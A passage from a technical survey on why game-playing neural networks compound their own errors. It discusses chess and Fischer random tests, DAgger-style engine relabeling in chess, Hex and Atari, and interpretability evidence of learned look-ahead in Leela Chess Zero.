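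Whole games are a better measure. Mészáros and colleagues held tournaments between the network and Stockfish at levels 0 to 4, with 100 games between each pair of players. In standard chess, the network came third of six and scored 61%. In Fischer random chess (Chess960), it came fifth and scored 36%.

The most likely cause of this fall is that the positions were unfamiliar. Stockfish's search works the same way in both games, so its performance should fall much less. Inferred weakness can't easily explain the network's fall, because the network sees no earlier moves and its labels contain no weak play to imitate. Stockfish at full strength also played the first ten moves for each side in the Fischer random games, so the network started from positions produced by excellent play.

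Illegal moves may account for part of the fall. The network chose a legal move 99.92% of the time in standard chess and 99.36% in Fischer random. If these errors are independent, about 3% of 40-move games would contain at least one in standard chess, compared with about 23% in Fischer random. The paper doesn't explain how the tournament treated illegal moves. If each one lost the game, they could account for up to about half of the 25-point fall. The test also changes the rules slightly as well as the positions, because castling works differently when the king and rook start on unusual squares. The network had no examples to learn this from.

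The network's ratings on Lichess seem to tell a different story. It reached 1550 in fast standard games and 1571 in Fischer random, which suggests no loss at all. But each rating comes from only 100 games, and the opponents were very different:

| | Standard | Fischer random |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 |
| Opponents' average rating | 1572 | 2041 |
| Games against humans | 14% | 57% |
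| Network's score, with draws as half | 44.5% | 30% |

Lichess rates standard chess and Fischer random separately, so 1571 in one group of players doesn't mean the same strength as 1550 in the other. The two Fischer random figures also fit together poorly. A player who scores 30% against opponents rated 2041 would normally have a rating of about 1890, so the opponents must have varied widely or the rating had not settled. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also depend on memorized openings and familiar patterns, and so play worse in Fischer random. If so, the network could play worse there and still have a similar rating. The tournament is better evidence because the opponents were the same in both forms of chess.

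In the two random-start experiments and the Fischer random tournament, a random number generator or a shuffled back rank made the positions unfamiliar. Nobody measured how the networks played after their own errors, which limits all three as tests of compounding error. Fischer random positions may also be stranger than those that follow a dropped pawn in an ordinary opening. If so, the fall from 61% to 36% exaggerates the effect of a typical mistake.

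### Why runs of errors are weak evidence

As in Tesauro's backgammon match, a network may make runs of errors only because some games are harder than others. Suppose that a fifth of its games are complicated, with a 5% chance of error on every move, and that it makes no errors in the rest. Its overall error rate is 1%, but its rate after the first error in a game is 5%, because only the complicated games contain errors. These rates are the same as in the earlier 40-move example, where the network's error rate rose after its first mistake.

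The choice of measure can also hide compounding. By McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's definition, a network that has lost its queen in a level game can't blunder again until its opponent makes a mistake, because it has fewer than 10 percentage points of winning chances left to lose. One blunder would then seem to make others less likely. Measuring losses in centipawns avoids this problem but counts many later errors that don't affect the result.

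Differences in difficulty also complicate tests on positions that researchers construct. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose language models 500 positions of each of three kinds: well-known openings, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with randomly placed pieces. The models saw the board but not the earlier moves. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns per move in the openings, 207 after random moves, and 729 on the random boards. Leela's average loss, with two seconds per move, also varied across the three kinds, from 4 to 54 centipawns, so either the positions differ in difficulty or Leela has trouble with unfamiliar positions too.

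Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of novelty and difficulty. They consider illegal moves better evidence because the same rules apply in every position. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in the openings to 8.2% after random moves and 51.6% on the random boards. This large effect may not carry over to networks trained only on chess. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained still made legal moves 90% of the time on boards with up to 15 knights.

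### A test with matched positions

A fair test would compare positions that are equally good and equally difficult but arose in different ways. It could work as follows:

1. The raw network plays many games. An engine finds its mistakes, and the researchers collect positions from a few moves after each one.
2. The researchers collect other positions that arose from sound play. They pair each of these with a position from the first group that has a similar evaluation, similar material, and about the same number of good moves.
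3. They also match the pairs for difficulty, using a measure that doesn't depend on game records, such as how long Stockfish must search before it settles on the best move.
4. The network chooses a move in every position, and the researchers compare its error rates in the two groups.

If the network errs more often in the positions that followed its own mistakes, its mistakes lead it to positions it handles badly. If the error rates are equal, the runs of errors in its games probably come from the difficulty of the positions.

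Positions that match the aftermath of a mistake will be scarce for the second step, because sound play from the normal start rarely leaves a player a pawn behind. The researchers could remove a pawn at the start and have a strong engine play both sides, but the network may also be unfamiliar with games that start this way, which would hide part of the effect. They could also use only positions in which the opponent has since made a mistake of similar size, so that the game is level again.

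The test would take little compute. If the true error rates were 1% and 2%, about 2,300 positions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Adding a third group of positions that followed human mistakes could also show whether the network's own mistakes affect its play differently. The ChessBench networks, for example, were trained on many positions that followed human errors, but their own errors may be of a different kind.

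No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison for a game network. Pleiss and colleagues come close. Their suggestions for future work include testing rare but reachable positions matched for material and number of legal moves. This would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, but it wouldn't distinguish positions that follow a player's own mistakes from other rare positions.

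Similar comparisons with text have had mixed results. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had language models continue passages that began either with real text or with text the model had written itself. If errors accumulated, the continuations of the model's own text should have been worse, but there was no noticeable difference. The models could even recover from deliberately distorted beginnings. Recovery may be harder in chess than in text, because a player who loses a queen has to go on without it even if the later moves are good.

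In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that errors led to more errors in a task where the difficulty stays the same. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, then checked whether the model did the hundredth addition correctly from the total in that record. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though adding to a wrong total is no harder than adding to a right one.

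The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse as it contained more errors. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the models work through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced the decline in models that answer directly.

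The models seem to continue a record full of errors in the same style, which resembles inferred weakness more than difficulty with unfamiliar positions. A similar experiment is possible in chess, where different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Researchers could give a network like Karvonen's two records that reach the same position, one through sensible moves and the other through blunders by both sides that happen to cancel out. Any difference in its next move would come from the record alone, since a network that sees only the board would have to play the same move both times.

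## Asking an engine to relabel the network's own positions

If a network plays badly after its own mistakes, the direct remedy is to train it on the right moves in those positions. DAgger does this by collecting positions from the network's own play and having an expert label them. A chess or Go engine works well as the expert because it can analyze any legal position, however unusual. It is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the new positions and how much from having more data.

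### The algorithm, line by line

Ross and colleagues write π* for the expert and π̂ for the learner, which in chess would be a network. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty data set D and any network π̂₁.
2. In round i, form a mixed player π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each move, it uses the expert with probability β_i and the current network otherwise.
3. Let the mixed player play some games of T moves.
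4. Ask the expert for its move in every position of these games.
5. Add the positions and the expert's answers to D.
6. Train a new network on all of D, and return to step 2.
7. After N rounds, keep the network that does best in validation.

With β₁ = 1, the expert makes every move in the first round, which is ordinary behavior cloning. After that, a builder can shrink the expert's share gradually, for example to a half, a quarter and an eighth, or set it to zero at once. A gradual decrease keeps the weak early networks from filling the data with positions that later networks will never reach, but Ross and colleagues report that setting the share to zero at once often works best.

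In step 4, the expert's answer becomes a label but doesn't change the game. If the network blunders, the game continues from the blunder, and the later positions reflect it. Because step 5 keeps the earlier data, the new network is still trained to get the old positions right.

An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell trained one network for move 1, then another for move 2 on the positions the first network led to, and so on. This method also trained each network on the positions it would face in play, but a 40-move game needed 40 networks, and a builder could not stop before training the last one.

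### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single network of the chosen type can achieve on the positions from all N rounds together. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one network in the sequence has an error rate of at most about ε_N + 1/T on the positions it reaches itself. Together with the bound based on recoverability, this implies that the network's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant.

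The proof treats training as a series of rounds in which the best available network on all the data so far is tested on positions from its own games. If it does badly, those positions join the data, and the next network is trained on them too. For suitable penalties, a known theorem shows that the networks' average error on their own new positions exceeds ε_N by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/N. At least one network must do as well as the average. With about T rounds, the limit on the excess is about 1/T per move, or a constant over a whole game.

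For 40-move games, this means about 40 rounds of unlimited games each, ignoring constants and logarithms. With only a few games per round, the proof requires a number of rounds proportional to T² ln(1/δ), where T is the number of moves per game and δ is the probability of failure. For T = 40 and δ = 5%, that is about 4,800 rounds. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would replace T² with T, which would reduce the number to about 120. Their kart controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

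The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and chess meets only some of them:

- **The expert must answer in every position the network visits.** An engine can do this, but an archive of grandmaster games can't. A living grandmaster could, but a million positions at ten seconds each would take 116 days without a break.
- **The penalty must be strongly convex in the learner's parameters**, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with at least a minimum curvature everywhere. This can hold for a linear steering rule, but not for a deep network. For chess networks, the theorem is a reason to expect improvement but not a proof of it.
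- **Some network must fit the combined data well.** The theorem remains true if ε_N is large, but it then promises little. If each error costs as much as losing a queen in a level game, an ε_N of 10% allows a loss of 1.9 points over 40 moves, in a game worth one.
- **The opponent must stay the same.** In a board game, the opponent helps to decide which positions arise. A network that learned from games against itself has no guarantee against an opponent that steers the game elsewhere, as the adversaries did with KataGo.

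### One round in chess

Suppose a network has learned from a million positions in grandmaster games, and its builder wants to add a million from its own play. At 80 positions per game, that takes 12,500 games. The network needs varied openings or some randomness in its early moves to avoid repeating the same game. The builder could also keep only one position from each of a million games, which requires more play but avoids many nearly identical positions.

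The engine then analyzes each position. The time depends on what the builder asks for:

| Engine's answer | Time per position | One processor | 100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, quick search | 0.05 seconds | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| Best move, longer search | 0.5 seconds | 6 days | 1.4 hours |
| Score for each of 30 legal moves | 1.5 seconds | 17 days | 4 hours |

The last row uses ChessBench's 50 milliseconds per move. None of these times is prohibitive by the standards of modern training runs, although several rounds of relabeling multiply the total time.

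In the game described earlier, the network takes a pawn with its bishop and loses the bishop to a pawn advance. Relabeling that game provides at least two useful examples that grandmaster games might not contain. In the position before the capture, the engine recommends a different move. After the pawn advance, it recommends the best way to limit the damage, such as giving up the bishop for a second pawn.

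The builder adds the new examples to the old ones and retrains on all two million. Before training on each new batch, the builder can also compare the network's moves with the engine's to measure the network's error rate on its own positions, which is the ε in the bound uTε.

### Three rounds of relabeling in Hex

Anthony and colleagues ran this procedure in Hex before they developed Expert Iteration. They began with the network that had learned the search's full distribution over moves. Its 100,000 training positions came from games played by the search limited to 1,000 simulations, partly to make the positions more varied. They then collected three more batches of 100,000 positions from games played by the latest network and labeled them all with the full search.

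The final network was 120 Elo points stronger than the first, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against it. Choosing its moves directly, it also won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had imitated, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. With so few games, its true winning rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 61%, so the result shows rough equality rather than an advantage.

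It is unclear how much of this gain came from relabeling the network's own positions, because the final network also had four times as much data. Separating the two effects would require a network trained on 400,000 positions from the search's games, which Anthony and colleagues don't report. More data alone can help a great deal. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small chess network learned to copy a larger one, and going from one million to six million positions mattered more than modest changes in the small network's size.

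The control would have been practical to run. On the machine that Anthony and colleagues used, a network-guided search of 10,000 simulations took 0.3 seconds, and the plain search was about twice as fast. Labeling another 300,000 positions with the plain search would have taken about half a day, plus the time to play the games. If the choice of positions accounted for 50 of the 120 Elo points, about 400 games between the two networks would probably have been enough to detect that effect.

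Anthony and colleagues give two reasons for taking positions from the network's games. These positions resemble those the network will face in play, and the network generates them faster than the search does. The speed alone would justify the choice, even if the network learned no more from these positions than from ones the search generated.

### An equal-sized comparison on Atari

An earlier experiment on Atari video games does have a control of equal size. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search Planning* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues trained networks to imitate a search program. For most decisions, the search tried 10,000 continuations of up to 300 steps each, and it took seconds to choose an action. The network took about a ten-thousandth of a second.

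One network learned from 800 complete games played by the search. Another began with 200 of the search's games. It then played 200 games itself, the search labeled every position, and the network retrained on all the data. After two more such rounds, it also had 800 games. The second procedure is a special case of DAgger, as a reviewer pointed out when Guo and colleagues submitted the paper. In the scores below, every player, including the search, made a random move 5% of the time:

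| Game | Search | Network trained on the search's games | Network trained partly on its own games | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 2% |
| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 215 | 17% |
| Enduro | 788 | 558 | 601 | 19% |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 | 0% |
| Q*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 22% |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 43% |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 670 | 0% |

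The search labeled the positions for both networks and the number of games was the same, so the differences between the two network columns come mainly from who chose the positions. The number of positions may differ somewhat, since some games last longer than others. Relabeling raised the score by 8% to 23% in four of the seven games and made almost no difference in the other three.

Guo and colleagues also doubled the data for Enduro, a driving game. With 1,600 games instead of 800, the network that learned from the search's play improved from 558 to 581, and the one that learned partly from its own play from 601 to 670. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they attribute the first network's small gain to the extra data having the wrong distribution. Both results fit the view that a learner needs positions from its own play, although the doubling test covered only one game.

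Even so, relabeling closed less than half of the gap in every game. In Space Invaders, the network scored less than a third as much as the search, and new positions didn't help at all, so most of its shortfall must have other causes. One possible cause is that the search could restore the game's exact state and try different actions from it, while the network saw only the last four images.

Random moves also account for part of the gap. Without them, the relabeled network's score in Breakout rose from 215 to 380, close to the search's 406. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the search still made random moves, but they suggest that the search handled random moves much better than the network did.

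### Mistakes that relabeling cannot repair

Relabeling helps less when the network's first blunder decides the game, as in the dead-end game. Before the network first departs from the expert's play, it reaches positions that more expert games would cover equally well. If that departure loses the queen to a strong opponent, the network mainly learns how to defend lost games from the relabeled positions that follow.

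In chess, however, the first departure is usually harmless. A network that disagrees with Stockfish in 43% of positions will leave Stockfish's path within a few moves but may not blunder until twenty moves later. By then its own preferences have shaped the type of game it is playing, and relabeling can teach it the right move in the position where it blundered. The theory's worst case, in which asking the expert adds nothing, is therefore probably too pessimistic for chess.

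Relabeling also can't help much when the right move depends on a calculation the network can't perform. If a sacrifice works only because of a long sequence of captures, the engine's label includes the move but not the calculation. The network might memorize the move for that position and still play it in a similar one where the sacrifice doesn't work.

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a comparable limit in language models trained on a teacher's corrections of their own output. The share of exactly correct outputs rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models when the teacher's advantage was a skill, but never exceeded about 30% when the answers depended on facts that the students lacked. The teacher put high probability on the right digits, but the students continued to spread theirs over candidates they couldn't tell apart. A label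 that depends on a long calculation may be just as arbitrary for a network that can't reproduce the calculation.

A builder can check for this problem by testing the network on positions it has already trained on. If it gets many of them wrong, more positions of the same kind are unlikely to help. If it gets them right but fails in new positions from its own games, further relabeling is more likely to help.

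Relabeling also does not correct the expert's own weaknesses. In Seaquest, a player earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but this takes longer than the 300 steps that the search looked ahead. The search therefore did not choose moves in order to save divers, and neither did the networks that copied it. Running the same search on more positions would only have produced more labels with the same fault.

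### Correct examples that taught nothing

DAgger failed in a July 2026 experiment even though the examples were correct and came from the right positions. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) gave language models a description of the rules of a small chess-like game and records of random games, and had them write programs that simulate the game. A search program then used the finished simulator to plan its moves.

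Aguilar Martín left out of the description the rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves, counting both sides. This rule decides only about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without it can therefore match every recorded game and still give the search wrong results.

For the DAgger test, the search played against itself with the faulty simulator, and the true game supplied the correct outcome of each move. The language model then wrote a new simulator from all the examples so far. After three rounds, the data contained 11 examples that revealed the missing rule, but none of the simulators included it. Players using these simulators scored between 28% and 42% against an opponent that used the true rules. When the description included the rule, the model programmed it correctly on the first attempt, and the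 player scored 53%.

Each of these conditions used only one series of attempts and 30 or 40 games, so the scores are imprecise. A larger test supports the main finding. Two language models each made 20 attempts with 40 recorded games, 20 with 120 and 20 with 200, and all 120 simulators lacked the rule. With 200 games, the chance that the records contained no example of the rule was below 1%.

This learner read the examples and rewrote a program, whereas training a chess network adjusts its weights a little in response to each error. A chess network therefore might not ignore 11 relabeled positions. Still, the experiment shows that choosing the right positions and labeling them correctly isn't always enough. KataGo may be a similar case among game networks, since it kept losing to new rings after nine rounds of training against earlier ones.

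### Random moves and weak players' games

Inserting random moves into games between strong players is one way to obtain unusual positions with less computation. Engine labels avoid Whittington's difficulty over what result to assign such a game, because they depend only on the position. But most random moves are mistakes that a trained network would never make, so the engine would spend much of its time on positions that the network won't reach.

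DAgger's mixed player is a compromise. If the engine makes 95% of the moves and the network the rest, the network makes about two of its side's 40 moves in each game. The games then contain the network's typical mistakes, followed mostly by sound play. This takes no extra engine time, because the engine's move is also the label for that position. But the games will rarely contain positions that follow several of the network's mistakes in a row.

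A builder can also use an engine to label positions from games by weak human players, as Ruoss and colleagues did for ChessBench. Each position takes as much engine time as in relabeling, but the builder labels the positions only once and can train any number of networks on them. DAgger needs new labels in each round because every new network reaches different positions.

A weakness of this approach is that humans and networks may make different mistakes. One could reduce the mismatch by searching the archive for positions where a human played the network's top move and the engine scores that move as a blunder. The rest of each game would show what follows a mistake the network is likely to make. If the archive already has engine scores, this would take no new engine time.

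### Asking only when the program is uncertain

If an expert's time is expensive, a builder may want to ask about only a few positions. *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, a master's thesis by Rajamäe (2026), tested this in chess with a program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. After each search, the program calculated how much the estimated results varied among the continuations of its chosen move. If the variation was unusually high compared with recent positions, the program requested a move from an expert. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, for example, it would do this in about 5% of positions.

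Rajamäe considered and rejected simpler measures of uncertainty. A position can be balanced without being difficult, as it is at the start of a game. A program can also spread its probability over many moves because they are all equally good, such as when every legal move gives checkmate.

In one version, Rajamäe adjusted the network's training target when the search and the expert preferred different moves, raising the expert's move to the same probability as the search's favorite and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the search gave its favorite 60%, the expert's move 10%, and the other moves 30% in total. After the correction, the first two have 40% each and the others 20%. This keeps the search's information about the remaining moves, which a label with only the expert's move would discard.

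The programs that queried an expert consistently beat one trained by self-play alone on the same number of samples, but the gain was small relative to the resources the queries required. The expert's answers improved the network's move probabilities, but these had little influence in the most uncertain positions, where the search relied mainly on its estimates of the result. In those positions, the network's first choice lost fewer centipawns than the move the search selected. A network that plays its first choice without search might therefore benefit more from the same answers.

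Rajamäe's program also differs from DAgger in whose move it plays. Whenever it queried the expert, it played the expert's move, so its games did not show what would have happened after its own choice. This prevents some mistakes during training but also removes the positions from which the program would learn to recover from them.

Mistakes concentrated in the uncertain positions, which supports querying the engine about those first. But a program that queries the engine only when its own uncertainty is high will miss its confident errors. KataGo, for example, often predicted a win with high confidence until just before it lost its ring of stones. Similarly, a search that never tries capturing a hanging queen gets no evidence that the position is uncertain.

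### Related methods in 2026

On-policy distillation, a method for training language models, is closely related to DAgger. As *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) defines it, a student model generates text, and a stronger teacher gives probabilities for the next word or word fragment at each point. In a board game, the network would play and a search would give probabilities for the possible moves in each position. DAgger trains on the data from every round, but standard on-policy distillation uses only the current student's output.

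On-policy distillation's penalty at each point is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the student's probability for each option and q is the teacher's. Behavior cloning on a full distribution instead minimizes a penalty equivalent to Σ q ln(q/p). The difference matters when there are several good moves. Suppose the teacher gives two equally good moves 50% each and the student puts 99% on one of them. The first formula gives a penalty of 0.64 and the second gives 1.61. On-policy distillation therefore penalizes the student less for settling on one good move, which is all a raw network needs to play.

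*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a procedure that deliberately follows a model's mistakes. The language model proposes several moves in a position. If Stockfish finds that every proposal lowers the winning chances by at least 5 percentage points, the procedure replaces the worst one with Stockfish's best move. The model then evaluates the position after each move and chooses a reply. If any evaluation or reply is off by 10 points or more, the procedure starts again from one of the positions with such an error.

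Once the model handles all the resulting positions acceptably, the procedure uses the model's evaluations of them to pick the best move in the preceding position. It drops positions where this short search doesn't improve on the model's original choice. As in DAgger, the model's errors lead to new training positions. But here Stockfish mostly checks the model's output, and the training target comes largely from the model's own search.

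*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a language model on its own positions using an engine's scores, but through reinforcement learning. The model plays against an engine, samples several moves in each position, and receives rewards based on the engine's scores. It can learn only from the moves it samples. If it gives the capture of a hanging queen a probability of 0.005, eight samples have only a 4% chance of including the capture, whereas relabeling would immediately use the capture as the training target. *VAM* addresses this by removing the moves already sampled from the model's options and sampling again until it finds the best move or reaches a limit.

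The closest recent work on raw chess networks is Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski's *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). They point out that Leela's Chessformer network learned from games in which a search chose the moves, but reaches different positions when it plays without one. They also argue that the search's distribution over moves is a poor guide to the best move for a player that can't search. They address both problems by having the raw network play against itself and rewarding moves that improve its estimate of the result, without querying any engine.

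After about 2,000 training steps, the share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. If the difference in positions had been weakening the network much, the gain might have been larger. However, the training was short, and the labels changed along with the positions, so the effect of the positions is hard to isolate. In a control experiment, a network trained further only on puzzles improved the most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points. Extra training positions can therefore make a network weaker overall if they differ too much from those in its games.

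No study from these two years seems to have tested DAgger on a raw network in chess or Go against a control network trained on the same number of engine-labeled positions from expert games. With a million positions per network and a quick search for each label, an engine could label both sets in little more than a day on one processor.

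## Whether training on its own games makes a network look ahead

An engine's label is most useful to a network that can reproduce the calculation behind it. A raw network, which plays without search, has to do any calculation inside its own layers. Look-ahead is computation inside the network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. One argument for self-play is that it produces look-ahead. This would help more than supplying missing positions, because a network that looks ahead could find the right move in a kind of position that was not in its training data. The strongest evidence of look-ahead in a chess network comes from a Leela Chess Zero network, but that network had learned from another network's games rather than its own.

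### Calculation and stored conclusions

Suppose White can put a knight on g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White can then give checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that picks the knight move may have calculated the capture and the rook move. Or it may have learned from many search labels that knight moves like this tend to be good when the enemy king has few squares to move to and a rook is ready to attack. In that case, only the search that made the labels looked ahead. Both networks play the same move, so puzzle scores alone can't distinguish them.

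Evidence of look-ahead has to come from inside the network. Its activations must contain information about a future move, and removing that information must change the move it chooses now. A probe can detect the information but can't show that it affects the choice. Researchers have to alter the activations to test that.

A network that had memorized the knight move, the capture and the rook move as a single pattern could still pass both tests. Memorization would be less likely if the network used the same internal steps for many different combinations, including some unlike any in the training data. Look-ahead is also a weaker claim than search, because a network can look ahead along only one line of play, while search compares several.

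### Finding the follow-up move inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network without its search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Its score for a move depends only on the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also keep information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

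They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each had one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. To remove puzzles that simple patterns might solve, they used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
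- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The results therefore apply to difficult tactics that Leela solves, many of them sacrifices, and don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

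The main test was activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They looked for a change that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the weak network, since such a change probably matters more for calculation than for simple patterns. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from its run on the altered board. If this made the winning move less likely, Leela's choice had depended on information at that square.

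Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, replacing the numbers at the follow-up's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take p from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from replacing the numbers at any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to take p from 50% to 37%. In the knight example, Leela's choice of the knight move depends heavily on information at h4, although the rook hasn't moved there yet.

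The researchers also traced how this information reaches the first move. A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, each with a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much every square receives from every other. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the single weight that links those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

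Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. When the follow-up was a rook move to h4, for example, they blocked information from leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the rook move but not what the rook would do from h4. In puzzles whose best line continued past the follow-up, this block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

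A probe predicted the destination of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy from the activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a randomly initialized copy of the network. Accuracy was so high partly because the researchers chose puzzles that have one clear best line and that Leela solves.

Together, these tests show that Leela represents the follow-up and that this representation affects its choice. The evidence is weaker for the opponent's reply, because replacing the activations at its destination had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined, so that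 head may partly specialize in sacrifices.

Some parts of these networks seem to rely on rules of thumb. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes an attention head in a later Leela network that picks out enemy pieces able to move to a given square. In one position, the head wrongly picked out a knight on d4 as able to reach f6. The developers believe that the head uses the information that some black knight and some black bishop can reach f6, then attends to every black knight or bishop a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away from that square. The knight on d4 was a bishop's move away. A network that looks ahead using parts like this could still miscalculate in positions where the rule of thumb fails.

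### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the tests to longer lines and reports that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead. This counts both sides' moves, so the seventh is the player's fourth. Replacing the activations at the destination of the player's third move had a noticeable effect on Leela's choice of move in most groups of puzzles. For the fourth move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Seven moves is about the limit of what Cruz could detect, and most of the evidence is for shorter lines.

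The effects also depended on whether the moves went to the same squares. A future move by the player mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece the player had last moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered less when all three moves went to different squares, and least when the player moved to the square the opponent had just moved to. This order held for the player's second and third moves, and partly for the fourth.

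If Leela had memorized each combination separately, the same order would be unlikely to appear at different distances. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism that works on a relationship between squares, however far ahead that relationship occurs. But the mechanism isn't uniform. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, mattered more in lines that didn't.

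Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares different lines. He found 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Disturbing the follow-up move's destination square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compared the two lines. These results come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles, so they are weaker evidence than the main patching results. Cruz writes that he can't determine whether Leela is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

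### When Leela finds the winning move and drops it

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would choose after each layer by leaving out what the later layers add. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten, the winning move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones.

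The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles. A probe read the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. So the failure seems to come after the look-ahead. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but overrides the solution in these puzzles.

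To test this, they changed the activations after layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, much more than changes in random directions did.

The change also did more than remove an override on the general set. The network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The new solutions included 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that nearly half of the 519 were puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a bolder network would solve more of them even if it had calculated nothing beforehand.

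The late layers also improve play far more than they harm it. When Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between the layers, the next-to-last layer had an Elo rating of 1670 and the full network 2268, a gap that gives the weaker player an expected score of about 3%.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's labels could have caused the problem. They ran the search used in self-play training on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its simulations went to the winning move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the labels would have been right. They think the positions most likely never did, which suggests that the data lacked enough similar sacrifices. Since the data came from self-play, self-play apparently did not produce these positions.

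### Whose games Leela learned from

All three studies examined the same network, which the Leela project calls T82. Jenner and colleagues state in an appendix that it was trained by supervised learning on search results from an earlier model. So an earlier Leela network played the games using search, T82 learned to predict the search's distribution over moves, and none of the training positions came from T82's own games.

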